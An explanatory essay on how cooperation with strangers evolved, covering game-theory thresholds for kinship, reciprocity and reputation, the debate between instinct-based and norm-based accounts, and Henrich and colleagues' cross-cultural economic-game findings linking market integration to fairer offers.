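# How markets, religions and family rules extended cooperation to strangers

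## Why is cooperation with strangers a puzzle?

Cooperation with strangers means help, trust, honesty or fair dealing between people who have no tie to each other and may never meet again. Social scientists call the disposition to behave this way impersonal prosociality. It is recent on today's scale. *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2021) describes how human societies grew over the last 12,000 years from fairly small communities into vast states, at different speeds on different continents. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich and colleagues (2010) infer from studies of other primates and small-scale societies that, for most of the human past, dealings beyond the local group probably carried danger, mistrust and exploitation. The main explanations of the change are the spread of markets,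 the courts that merchants ran for themselves, belief in gods who watch and punish, and the weakening of extended families.

### The arithmetic of helping

Suppose one person can pay a cost, c, to give another person a larger benefit, b. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls someone who pays the cost a cooperator and someone who does not a defector. For example, a seller might spend 1 extra on sound goods, from which the buyer gains 3. With these values of c and b, two people who both cooperate each end up with 3 − 1 = 2. If only one cooperates, that person loses 1 and the other gains 3. If neither does, both get 0. Each person is therefore better off by 1 if they defect, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

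The same problem arises in whole populations. Take 100 people, half of them cooperators, who all deal with one another equally often. Under Nowak's formula, the cooperators earn an average payoff of about 0.5 and the defectors about 1.5. If people copy whoever is doing well, or if the better-off raise more children, defection spreads until the average payoff is 0, compared with 2 if everyone cooperated. Cooperation therefore needs some mechanism that directs more of its benefits to cooperators.

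A gene that disposes its carrier to help a brother tends to help copies of itself, because the brother has a one in two chance of carrying it too. Natural selection favours helping when r > c/b, where r is the chance that two people share a gene by descent, c is what the helper loses and b is what the recipient gains. If c/b is 1/3, selection favours helping a brother (r = 1/2) but not a cousin (r = 1/8), who would have to gain more than 8 times what the helper loses. Between strangers, r is close to zero. Shared upbringing is a poor substitute for shared genes. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite an analysis of a Fijian community of about 200 people that put relatedness through common role models at 0.053 at most, so the recipient would have to gain about 19 times what the helper loses.

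People also help those who can help them back. The best-known strategy for doing so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at the first meeting and afterwards copies whatever the other person did last time. Let w be the chance, after each meeting, that the same two people meet again. They can then expect 1/(1 − w) meetings in all. Two tit-for-tat players earn b − c at every one of them. A cheat who faces a tit-for-tat player takes b once and nothing afterwards. Honesty beats cheating when

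(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 3, returning favours is better than cheating only if the chance of meeting again exceeds 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the pair expects one and a half meetings worth 2 each, a total of 3, which is also what a cheat gains from one meeting. A trader in a busy port who sees 1 customer in 100 again can expect 1.01 meetings with each, so honest dealing brings him about 2.02 and cheating brings him 3. The prospect of returned favours would give him a reason to be honest only if the benefit exceeded 100 times the cost. He may be honest anyway, but the reason would then be something other than reciprocity, such as conscience or fear of the law.

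The 1/3 threshold is optimistic because it assumes that nearly everyone else already plays tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player loses 1 the first time he meets each cheat, so if half the population cheats, w must exceed 1/2 for him to do better than the cheats. A lone tit-for-tat player among cheats does worse than they do, however often they meet.

A customer who never comes back can still tell others how he was treated, so reputation can sustain cooperation without repeat dealings. Let q be the chance that a person knows the record of the one he is dealing with, and suppose that cooperators help everybody except those they know to be defectors. Among them, a cooperator earns b − c, while a defector earns b(1 − q) because he profits only from people who don't know his record. Cooperators earn more when q > c/b, the same threshold as before. In a village where nine people in ten know a man's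 record, a cheat averages 0.3 against an honest man's 2. In a city where one in twenty knows it, the cheat averages 2.85. Henrich and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the power of reputation falls roughly with the logarithm of community size, and ethnographic evidence that communities without effective punishment tend to split at around 300 people. In *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Righi and Takács (2018) simulated players on a network and found that reputation worked best when it travelled inside closed triads, groups of three people who all know one another. Villages have many such triads, but a traveller passing through belongs to none of them.

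Nowak gives two more rules. In one, cooperators survive by clustering together in a network, but only if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours each person deals with, which in the example means fewer than three neighbours. In the other, groups of cooperators outgrow groups of defectors. A cultural version of this idea, in which groups spread their customs rather than their genes, is important in the debate over how large societies arose.

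Cooperation with strangers is hard to explain because relatedness (r), the chance of meeting again (w) and the chance of knowing the other person's reputation (q) are all near zero at once. Relatives, neighbours and regular partners have good reasons to help each other, and the research summarised in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* finds that kinship, reciprocity and reputation all shape who helps whom. A textbook chapter, *Cooperation*, criticises discussions of the subject for too often beginning by calling it a puzzle, and for cooperation in general that criticism seems fair.

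### Rules of thumb and the settings they fit

People follow simple rules when they help a neighbour, and hardly anyone does this arithmetic first. In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that much moral behaviour rests on heuristics, which he defines as mental processes that ignore part of the available information and do not try to compute the best possible action. Tit-for-tat is a heuristic because it uses only the partner's last move. A moral heuristic is a simple rule of conduct, such as "return favours", that works well in the setting it fits.

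Ecological rationality is the idea that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the setting in which it is used. Gigerenzer's favourite illustration is organ donation. About 12% of Germans and 28% of Americans had signed up as donors, while 99.9% of the French and Austrians were donors. He doubts that kindness explains so large a gap. He argues that most people everywhere follow the same heuristic, "if there is a default, do nothing about it". French law makes people donors unless they opt out, while German law requires them to opt in.

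A mismatch arises when a heuristic that suited an earlier social setting gives poor results in a changed one. One example is tit-for-tat, the rule of cooperating in the first dealing with a partner and then copying that partner's last move. In a village where the chance of meeting again is 0.9, it rewards honest partners and punishes cheats. If someone who follows this rule moves to a port where the chance is 0.01, he still cooperates in every first dealing, but almost every dealing is now a first one, so the threat of retaliation that protected him in the village rarely applies.

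People can change the setting as well as the rule, and they do it largely through norms. A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, which people maintain by learning it, approving of those who follow it and punishing those who do not. Norms need not involve cooperation. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that approval and punishment can sustain any costly habit, including food taboos and harmful practices such as foot-binding. They also describe a group that cooperates in warfare and fishing, while its neighbours just downstream, in the same environment, cooperate only in house building and communal ritual.

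An institution is a lasting set of norms and roles that governs an activity, such as marriage, worship or trade. Some institutions stay informal and others become written law. An institution can make it worthwhile to be honest with strangers. Suppose the port appoints an inspector who catches one cheating trader in four and fines him 5. Cheating saves the trader 1 but costs him 1.25 on average, so he now does better to be honest, even with a customer he will never see again. However, someone has to pay the inspector, and everyone would prefer that someone else did. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, and any explanation that relies on punishment has to address it.

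### Three games with real money

Researchers study how people treat strangers by paying them to play one-shot games, in which the players meet once and so cannot build a relationship. Much of the evidence on fairness comes from three of these games. Henrich and colleagues set the stake in each at one day's local wage.

In the dictator game, Player 1 divides a sum of money between himself and an anonymous Player 2, who has no say. If Player 1 cared only about his own money, he would give nothing.

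In the ultimatum game, Player 1 proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if Player 2 rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, Player 2 would accept any positive amount, and Player 1, expecting this, would offer the smallest amount possible. In the version that Henrich and colleagues used, Player 2 decided which offers to refuse before hearing the actual offer.

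The third-party punishment game adds an onlooker, Player 3, to a dictator game. Player 3 receives half as much as the stake and may spend a fifth of that to punish Player 1, the dictator, who then loses three times what Player 3 spent. Player 3 gains nothing by punishing, so the amount spent measures how much people will give up to enforce fairness between others.

With a stake of $100, the payoffs might run like this:

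| Game | What the players do | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Player 1 gives $20 | $80 | $20 | no such player |
| Ultimatum | Player 1 offers $20, Player 2 accepts | $80 | $20 | no such player |
| Ultimatum | Player 1 offers $20, Player 2 rejects | $0 | $0 | no such player |
| Third-party punishment | Player 1 gives $10, Player 3 does nothing | $90 | $10 | $50 |
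| Third-party punishment | Player 1 gives $10, Player 3 pays $10 to punish | $60 | $10 | $40 |

Most real players are less selfish than the money-maximizer. In a meta-analysis of 616 dictator-game treatments, summarised in *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*, dictators gave away about 28% of the stake on average, and about 64% of them gave something.

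### What anonymous play can and cannot reveal

These games are useful because they deliberately set w and q to zero and hide any kinship between the players. If people understand the rules, believe them, and still give money away, the reasons that sustain cooperation in a small group cannot justify the giving. Whether it comes from old instincts or learned norms has long been disputed. Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2020) add in *Preferences and constraints* that private decisions can bring out preferences that daily life suppresses, for instance where people must share whenever a relative asks, and that anonymous play may plausibly reflect local norms for dealing with strangers. The dictator game is the cleanest test of the three. An offer in the ultimatum game reflects both fairness and a guess about what the other player will refuse.

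Players may not believe they are anonymous, though. In a small town, they know that the unseen partner is a neighbour and that a researcher is running the session. Caviola and Faulmüller (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, review experiments in which people became less generous when others who mattered could not observe them and less was expected of them. They conclude that people mostly want to appear fair, to themselves as well as to others. Henrich and colleagues ran double-blind versions of their games to check, and judged that differences in perceived anonymity were unlikely to explain their main results. It is harder to tell why people give. In the experiments reported in *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, polite people gave more, while compassion made no difference once real money was at stake.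 This fits the idea that the games measure norm-following better than kindness.

Anonymous games also leave out real relationships by design. On the Fijian island of Yasawa, Gervais had people play games with photographs of members of their own community in front of them. These players were both more generous and more punitive than players in anonymous games.

The most damaging evidence comes from *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), which compared the same people's choices in several games with their behaviour in the field and their own reports of past behaviour. It found that the games explained both poorly. *Variability in repeated economic games* reports a correlation of 0.03 in that experiment and 0.14 across earlier studies. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation in behaviour.

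That is a strong reason not to use a dictator game to pick out honest individuals. It is a weaker objection to comparing how well people in different societies treat an unknown partner on average, because averages can differ for a reason even when single decisions are very noisy. But the comparison requires players in both places to have understood the game in the same way, and the bare instructions that experimenters favour leave each player to decide what real situation the game resembles.

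## Does fairness to strangers come from old instincts or from learned norms?

People who give money to a partner they will never meet may be applying a rule that evolved for dealings with neighbours, or following a norm they learned from their society. Qirko (2021), in *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, divides researchers on this question roughly into two camps. One explains the giving by the evolved mental capacities that individuals use to make decisions. The other puts more weight on group norms and competition between groups. The first view implies that the earliest city dwellers were already disposed to be fair to strangers, whereas the second implies that societies had to develop that disposition, and some may have developed it further than others.

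### Instincts that misfire

For most of the human past, someone who refused to help a companion risked losing that companion's help for decades. Natural selection may therefore have given people simple rules such as "be kind at first, then return favours". *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter abroad in a place he will never revisit. No law requires the tip, the waiter is not a relative, and nobody who knows the traveller is watching. On the misfire, or mismatch, account, he is applying a rule that made sense at home. Henrich and colleagues, who favour the rival account, describe this one as the claim that people mistakenly extended rules of thumb for kin and regular partners to strangers as farming made societies larger.

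Burnham and Johnson (2005), in *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation*, argue that costly kindness to anonymous strangers is long known, maladaptive, and a product of selection between individuals. They are responding to researchers who regard it as newly documented, adaptive, and a product of selection between groups. Maladaptive behaviour lowers reproductive success, but it may still be admirable. Hagen and Hammerstein, in *Game theory and human evolution*, criticise the cultural explanation of experiments on this behaviour and conclude that the results expose limits in the models of the mind that economists and evolutionary biologists commonly use.

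In *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, Fehr and Henrich (2003) object that people are too discerning for the misfire account to be true. Their subject is strong reciprocity, the willingness to repay kindness and punish unfairness at one's own expense, without expecting a later reward. Suppose that player A chooses whether to cooperate, and player B sees the choice before responding. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If A cooperates and B defects, A gets 0 and B gets 7. A purely selfish B always defects. In similar experiments with several levels of cooperation, between 40% and 60% of B players instead matched A's generosity, and often a similar share gave nothing, whatever A did.

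People treat strangers differently from regular partners, which suggests they are not simply misapplying rules for repeated dealings. Fehr and Henrich cite an experiment in which players could contribute to a common pot and punish those who held back. Contributions reached 95% of the players' money when the same people kept playing together, and 60% to 70% when they met only once. Evidence from other primates also counts against that explanation. Many species live in small groups and meet the same companions repeatedly, yet researchers have seen nothing close to strong reciprocity in any of them. Zoo primates that live in unnaturally large groups do not start cooperating by mistake either.

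The primate comparison shows that small groups and repeated meetings are not enough to produce human generosity. This leaves the misfire account incomplete but does not refute it, because humans may have had something else that other primates lacked. The evidence on partners and strangers counts much more against an instinct that cannot tell the two apart than against one that can but still favors some generosity to strangers in case they meet again.

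### The error-management model

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) developed that version in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*. They start from the fact that nobody who meets a stranger can be certain they will never meet again. A person can therefore make the mistake of wasting one favour on someone she never sees again, or of losing a whole relationship by turning away someone who would have become a regular partner.

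Suppose a woman loses 1 by helping a stranger she never meets again, but has a net gain of 10 if they meet again and form a lasting relationship. If she has a 20% chance of meeting each stranger again, helping ten would on average gain her 20 from two of them and lose her 8 on the rest, leaving her 12 ahead. Helping everyone benefits her as long as more than one stranger in eleven comes back. If only one in a hundred comes back, as in a busy port, helping a hundred strangers gains her 10 and loses her 99. A rule of helping everyone that served her ancestors well would then leave her worse off.

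Delton and colleagues used a computer simulation to test whether natural selection would favour such generosity. In each run, they paired up 500 agents. Some pairs met once, while others met for a random number of rounds. Each agent saw an imperfect clue about which type of pair it was in, then either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout. Agents that earned more tended to leave more offspring, which inherited their dispositions with occasional small mutations, over 10,000 generations. Agents in the first generation followed the textbook rule and cooperated only when they thought the relationship would last.

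In one setting, half the pairs met only once, a favour cost the giver 1 and brought the other player 3, and agents who judged an encounter to be one-shot were wrong 16% of the time. They still evolved to cooperate in 87% of the encounters they judged to be one-shot when lasting relationships averaged 5 rounds, and in 96% when the average was 10. When clearer clues reduced the error rate to 7%, agents still cooperated 47% of the time with an average of 10 rounds.

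The reason is the size of the two mistakes. Over 10 rounds, two cooperators earn 10 × (3 − 1) = 20 each. An agent who defects against a tit-for-tat player takes 3 and then gets nothing more, so the defection costs it 17. Helping in a true one-shot encounter costs 1. An agent who helps despite being 84% sure that there will be no second meeting therefore gains, on average,

0.16 × 17 − 0.84 × 1 ≈ 1.9.

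That figure holds only if every lasting partner cooperates. If only a share x of them do, the gain falls to 2.88x − 1, which is positive only when x is above about 35%. Kindness to strangers can evolve this way only in a population where reciprocity is already fairly common.

In another set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to believe a relationship would last could evolve. They became very reluctant to conclude that an encounter was one-shot. With the same costs and benefits, they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot encounters and defected in only 1% of repeated ones. These agents distinguish partners from strangers but are still generous to strangers, the pattern that Fehr and Henrich used as evidence against the misfire account.

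One-shot cooperation evolved across many settings, including when agents defected by accident 5% of the time and when a strategy that never forgives replaced tit-for-tat. It failed to evolve mostly where relationships were too short or favours too small for reciprocity itself to succeed. In some simulated worlds, 90% of pairs met only once. Delton and colleagues think that even 10% is probably ten times too high for human ancestors who lived in bands.

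*Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies* (Boyd and Richerson, 2022) collects evidence that mobile hunter-gatherers cooperated in large numbers to hunt, build shared facilities, wage war, form alliances and trade. If such gatherings were common, ancestral social life was less close-knit than the misfire account implies. Still, a large communal hunt among people who share a language and will meet again next season is very different from an anonymous sale in a port. The evidence weakens the idea that ancestral cooperation was always small in scale, but it doesn't show that one-shot encounters were frequent.

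### Why the result is fragile

Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, criticise the use of the word "misfire". Once they restricted the agents' psychology enough for selection to have a clear direction, the behaviour that evolved was consistent with that of an unbiased, rational agent. In the example of the ten strangers, someone who calculated correctly would help all ten, without needing an instinct that distorts her view of the odds. Delton and colleagues label an encounter "one-shot" when it is more likely than not to be one-shot, and a 16% chance of a valuable relationship can be reason enough to help.

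The other criticism is that the agents are too rigid. They can reciprocate only through tit-for-tat and cannot change course when they learn that a relationship will last, so a single refusal at the start prevents all later cooperation. Suppose instead that the woman in the example turns a stranger away, meets him again, and the two then begin to cooperate. If the relationship consists of five dealings worth 2 each, she loses one dealing, or 2, instead of all 10. Helping all ten strangers would then save her 4 but waste 8. Helping is worthwhile only if more than one stranger in three comes back, which is the c/b threshold for ordinary reciprocity. Zimmermann and Efferson found that one-shot reciprocity did not reliably evolve when individuals could respond to new information about how long a relationship would last.

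They also cite Zefferman's *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, which allowed forms of reciprocity other than tit-for-tat and found that one-shot cooperation still did not evolve reliably. Repeated dealings can settle into many stable patterns besides cooperating from the start, so a newcomer does better to find out how the people around him behave than to cooperate automatically. Zefferman sees this as an argument for a psychology that learns norms.

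Delton and Krasnow (2014) answered with a story about a traveller who refuses to share a cab with a man at an airport, reasonably assuming that they will never meet again. The man turns out to head the department where the traveller hopes to get a job. People sometimes judge each other on a first meeting and give no second chance, and in those cases the model's original calculation applies. Simulations cannot show how often this happened among human ancestors. The model shows that selection for reciprocity can produce kindness to strangers under plausible conditions, but not that it had to.

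### How norms could retrain the instincts

Researchers who favour learned norms accept that people have instincts for dealing with kin and partners, but argue that later norms and institutions adjusted those instincts to life among strangers. In their account, children and newcomers copy others because they cannot test every custom for themselves.

They often copy the successful. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, use a standard formula for this in a simulation of a shared resource. A person who earns P₁ meets someone who earns P₂ and adopts that person's behaviour with probability

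1/(1 + e^(−δ(P₂ − P₁))),

where δ measures how strongly people respond to success. If δ = 1, someone who earns 1 less than a neighbour copies the neighbour 73% of the time, while the neighbour copies him only 27% of the time. By itself, this habit spreads selfishness, since shirkers earn more than the cooperators around them.

When people copy whoever is doing best, punishment can make defending the village spread instead of shirking. Suppose that each person who helps defend the village loses 1 point, and that a shirker loses 3 points if everyone punishes him and proportionately less if fewer people do. If more than a third of the villagers punish, shirkers do worse than defenders, so defending spreads. If fewer than a third punish, shirking spreads. A village can therefore settle into either state. The same reasoning applies to any other rule, whether or not it benefits the village.

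Punishers still do worse than people who obey the rules but leave the punishing to others, which is the second-order free-rider problem. The difference is small once nearly everyone obeys. If a punisher loses 0.5 each time he punishes a shirker, and only one villager in a hundred shirks, he loses an average of 0.005 for each villager he deals with. A modest tendency to copy the majority can outweigh so small an incentive to stop punishing. If 70% of the village punishes, and each learner looks at three people and does what most of them do, 78% of the learners will punish, as will 88% of the learners who then copy them. Gupta and colleagues describe an explanation of this kind, in which punishing spreads within groups because people conform and between groups because people copy the successful.

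Copying the majority also keeps neighbouring groups different. A migrant who joins a village brings his genes but tends to adopt local customs, so migration erodes genetic differences between groups much faster than cultural ones. Because cultural differences persist, norms can spread when the groups that hold them outcompete, absorb or are copied by other groups, a process called cultural group selection. Henrich and colleagues list conquest and assimilation, imitation of more successful societies, and deliberate choices by leaders among the ways this can happen, so a custom can disappear without anyone dying.

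Many evolutionary researchers doubt that this last step is necessary. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue that selection on individuals is enough to explain how groups build irrigation works and defend villages, because punishers need not punish every offence and free riders can start cooperating after being punished. Price (2008) reviewed two books that promoted group-selection explanations of human cooperation and found those explanations premature.

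Another difficulty is that customs spread slowly when they depend on one group replacing another. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used ethnographic records from New Guinea to estimate that about 2% to 31% of groups broke up and were replaced each generation. They calculated that, at such rates, a single beneficial custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to replace its rival. The last 12,000 years would allow 12 to 24 such replacements in a row, or more if several customs spread together. That is fast enough to help explain the gradual growth of states, but too slow to explain changes that happened within a century or two. However, the estimate covers only the replacement of groups that collapse, and people can also imitate a prosperous neighbour while their own society survives.

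Repeated dealings and group competition may also work better together than either does alone. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, found that neither reliably sustained cooperation on its own in their models. When people met repeatedly, strategies evolved that were neither clearly cooperative nor clearly selfish, and these undermined cooperation. Combining the two forces raised cooperation by more than the sum of their separate effects. In an accompanying experiment in Papua New Guinea, people responded more cooperatively to members of their own group than to outsiders, a pattern known as parochialism. Competition between groups gives people a reason to be good to fellow members they don't know, but much less reason to be fair to a foreigner, so the theory needs a further step in which groups extend their norms to outsiders.

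### Habits from daily life

The psychologist David Rand and colleagues explain fairness to strangers mainly through learning, without requiring competition between groups. Their social heuristics hypothesis proposes that people turn behavior that usually benefits them in daily life into an intuitive habit. Someone whose honesty is usually rewarded becomes honest by default and carries the habit into a game played only once. If he stops to think, he may notice that he would earn more by being selfish.

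Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, created habits of cooperation in the laboratory. Some participants first played Prisoner's Dilemmas in which each round had a 7 in 8 chance of leading to another, which makes cooperation worthwhile. For others the chance was 1 in 8. When everyone then played one-shot games, participants from the long games gave more and trusted more than those from the short games. Years of living in a town with honest courts might have a much larger effect than an hour in a laboratory.

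The claim that people cooperate more when they decide quickly has held up less well. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported that people gave more to a common project under time pressure. Rand (2016) pooled 67 studies that encouraged intuition in various ways and found 17% more cooperation in games where selfishness always earned more. But Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) combined 21 replications of one of the 2012 experiments and found a difference of −0.37 percentage points, which is practically zero. A gap of about 10 points appeared only when they excluded participants who had missed the time limits, including about two-thirds of those told to hurry. That gap may simply reflect differences between people who manage to answer quickly and those who don't. The replications remove one of the main supports for the idea that people are intuitively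 generous, but they do not affect the evidence that daily experience shapes habits.

### Fairness as a way to keep partners

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality*, trace fairness to people's freedom to choose their partners. Suppose two equally skilled hunters can bring home 10 units of meat together. If one insists on keeping 7, the other can leave and join somebody who keeps only 6, and others may offer better terms still. The bidding stops at an equal split, since nobody has any reason to accept less than he could get elsewhere. If one hunter contributes twice as much, the same bargaining favours giving him a larger share. A hunter does worse if he takes so much that he loses partners or gives away more meat than he needs to. On this view, natural selection gave people a sincere concern for dividing the gains of cooperation fairly, because having one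 is a reliable way to earn a good reputation.

This view has trouble explaining why people give money away in anonymous dictator games, where they have no partner to attract and no rival to outbid. Its defenders answer that a sincere sense of fairness operates even when nobody is choosing a partner, which is close to the misfire account. Punishment is harder to explain. Someone who wants good partners can walk away from a bad one, but in third-party punishment games, onlookers spend their own money to punish people who have done nothing to them. Learned norms explain this more directly.

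### What each view implies about differences between societies

The competing accounts all explain why people give money away in a laboratory, so a single experiment with students can hardly separate them. Comparing societies is more useful, because each account has a different explanation for why some populations are fairer than others.

| Account | Expected differences between societies | Difficult evidence |
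|---|---|---|
| Misfiring instinct | Small, since all humans share the instinct. People in small communities should be at least as generous as city dwellers | Large and systematic differences in offers |
| Error management | Generosity rises where strangers often become partners and falls where people can be sure that they won't | Generosity that persists after long experience of true one-shot dealings |
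| Cultural group selection | Large differences between groups, including neighbours in similar environments, with wider fairness in societies whose norms have had to support exchange among strangers | Norms that change much faster than groups can displace or copy one another |
| Social heuristics | Generosity follows what pays in daily life and can change within a lifetime | Habits that stay the same when daily incentives change |
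| Mutual benefit | One sense of fairness everywhere, applied to different readings of the game and different opportunities to change partners | Differences that remain when people understand the game alike and have similar opportunities |

Henrich and colleagues found that people in communities that buy more of their food offer more to anonymous partners, which is hard to explain by a fixed instinct. The finding is weaker evidence against the error-management model, because a villager who regularly sells at a market may have learned that strangers often come back as customers, and the model would then predict more generosity from him. The finding is also compatible with the mutual-benefit view, since markets offer a wide choice of partners and people may learn there to treat an anonymous game as a trade. Researchers also disagree about religion. Those who favour cultural group selection often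 count belief in watchful gods among the norms that helped groups to grow, while others regard it as a way for people to police one another.

Theories that fairness is learned can more easily explain why generosity varies at all, because the variation follows from how people learn. Instinct theorists must also explain how local experience adjusts the instinct, and the more they attribute to experience, the closer they come to the learned accounts.

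## Do people who buy more of their food treat strangers more fairly?

On average, people who buy more of their food do treat strangers more fairly, at least in one-shot games played for money. Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists twice ran such games in small societies around the world. Both times, offers rose with market integration, the extent to which people depend on buying and selling. But the finding rests on few societies, so each one that doesn't fit the pattern deserves a close look.

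### The first round

Researchers had mostly played the ultimatum game with university students, who behave much alike in America and Europe. This similarity could mean that all humans share one sense of fairness, or only that universities are similar places. Henrich's team ran the game among the Hadza and Sangu of Tanzania, the Orma of Kenya, the Shona of Zimbabwe, the Aché of Paraguay, the Tsimane of Bolivia, the Machiguenga of Peru, the Quichua and Achuar of Ecuador, the Mapuche of Chile, the Torguuds and Kazakhs of Mongolia, the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, and the villagers of Lamalera in Indonesia. Students in Los Angeles served as a comparison. Some sites also tried other games, but only the ultimatum game was used at every site (Henrich 2004).

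In the project's first results, published in 2001, average offers ranged from about a quarter of the stake among the Machiguenga to well over half in Lamalera, where men hunt whales in crews. Henrich and Smith (2005), in *Comparative Experimental Evidence from Machiguenga, Mapuche, Huinca, and American Populations*, report much greater variation between groups than earlier work had suggested.

The team's fuller account, *Economic man in cross-cultural perspective* (2005), attributes a substantial portion of the variation between societies to market integration and to the payoff to cooperation, which is how much people gain by working with others. The payoff is high for a whaler who cannot hunt without a crew. Individual players' age, wealth and other traits did not consistently explain their offers.

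The weak point of this round was its measure of market integration. Henrich and colleagues later admitted that they had no precise figures and had ranked the societies using the guesses of the ethnographers who worked at each site.

### Fifteen populations and a food survey

For the second round, published in 2010, Henrich and colleagues ran the dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games with 2,148 people in 15 populations, five of which had taken part in the first round. The stake was a day's local wage, which was $50 in rural Missouri and around $2 in many of the poorer places.

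Players heard the rules in their own language, first as a group and then alone, while the experimenter used real coins and notes to show what each person would receive. Each player had to work out the payoffs correctly in two test cases in a row before playing. Assistants stopped players who were waiting from discussing the game. In some earlier experiments outside the project, young activists had told whole villages to split the money equally, and nearly everyone had obeyed.

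Researchers replaced the ethnographers' guesses with a food survey. They asked households what they had eaten in the past 24 hours and how much of it they had bought, checked whether the day was typical, and repeated the survey where diets changed with the seasons. They then converted the answers into calories and averaged them within each community.

The share of calories people buy measures how they eat, which is not quite the same as how much they trade. A clerk who buys all his food and never sells anything counts as fully integrated into the market. Henrich and colleagues also recorded trips to market, wage work and buying goods for resale, but dropped these measures because none worked well at every site. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the share of calories bought had a correlation of only 0.21 with trips to market and about −0.1 with buying for resale.

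The averages were as follows. Offers are percentages of the stake, and a dash means that the population did not play that game.

| Population | Calories bought (%) | Average community size | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Third-party game offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza, Tanzania | 0 | 43 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 1 | 309 | 41 | 44 | 33 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 7 | 314 | 26 | 27 | 20 |
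| Yasawa, Fiji | 21 | 109 | 35 | 40 | 27 |
| Shuar, Ecuador | 22 | 498 | 35 | 37 | 37 |
| Sursurunga, Papua New Guinea | 24 | 186 | 41 | 51 | 37 |
| Gusii, Kenya | 28 | 4,063 | 33 | 40 | 36 |
| Maragoli, Kenya | 43 | 3,843 | 35 | 25 | 34 |
| Dolgan and Nganasan, Siberia | 63 | 612 | 37 | 43 | – |
| Samburu, Kenya | 69 | 2,000 | 40 | 35 | 31 |
| Isanga village, Tanzania | 70 | 1,500 | 36 | 38 | 33 |
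| Orma, Kenya | 72 | 125 | 42 | – | – |
| Sanquianga, Colombia | 82 | 1,931 | 47 | 48 | 43 |
| Accra, Ghana | 100 | 44 (workplaces) | 42 | 44 | 28 |
| Rural Missouri, United States | 100 | 1,813 | 47 | 48 | – |

### What the regression predicts

The main analysis was a regression, a method that estimates how much an outcome changes with one factor while holding others constant. The outcome was each player's offer, and the main factors were market integration and whether the player followed a world religion, here Islam or Christianity. The regression also held constant age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size.

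In the dictator game, each extra percentage point of purchased calories went with an offer 0.17 points higher, so moving from 0% to 100% adds 17 points. Following a world religion instead of a local one, or none, adds another 6.4. Together they predict an offer about 23 points higher. The same sum for all three games looks like this:

| Game | Effect of 1 more point of purchased calories | Effect of going from 0% to 100% | Effect of a world religion | Both together |
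|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.17 | 17 | 6.4 | about 23 |
| Ultimatum | 0.098 | 10 | 10.4 | about 20 |
| Third-party punishment | 0.11 | 11 | 0.45 | about 11 |

These totals span most of the gap between the least and most generous populations, but they compare a foraging camp with a city. A more ordinary rise of 20 points in purchased calories predicts offers only 2 to 3.4 points higher. Since players could only offer multiples of 10%, a gain of 3.4 points is equivalent to about one player in three offering 10 points more. The estimates are also imprecise. Allowing two standard errors either way, the 17-point estimate for the dictator game ranges from about 10 to 24.

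Across the 15 population averages, purchased calories and dictator offers have a correlation of 0.72, so one accounts for 52% of the variation in the other. Among individual players, the whole regression accounts for only about 10% of the variation in dictator offers, because people in the same village differ widely. The result describes average differences between communities and would be a poor guide to which of two strangers is more generous.

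The pattern is also clearest in the dictator game. The same correlation, calculated from the averages in the table, is about 0.43 for the ultimatum game and 0.31 for the third-party game. The effect in those two games is clearer in the regressions because they adjust for other differences between players, so that result depends more on choosing the right adjustments.

Within a community, households that bought more of their food did not make noticeably higher offers. Henrich and colleagues expected this, because they think whole communities share norms. The result is a problem for the idea that people become fair simply through their own shopping. However, a survey of what a family ate yesterday is a noisy measure of how that family usually gets its food, so it could miss a small effect.

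### The awkward cases

The Au buy only 1% of their calories but give away 41% of the stake in the dictator game, as much as people in Accra. In the first round, the ethnographer David Tracer found that the Au and their neighbours the Gnau sometimes offered more than half in the ultimatum game, and that other players rejected these offers. He attributed this to local customs of gift-giving, in which an unrequested gift puts the receiver in debt, so people give generously to gain influence over others and refuse gifts to avoid the obligation. The team then deliberately added the Sursurunga, another New Guinea society with similar customs, although this made its own hypothesis harder to confirm. The Sursurunga behaved the same way.

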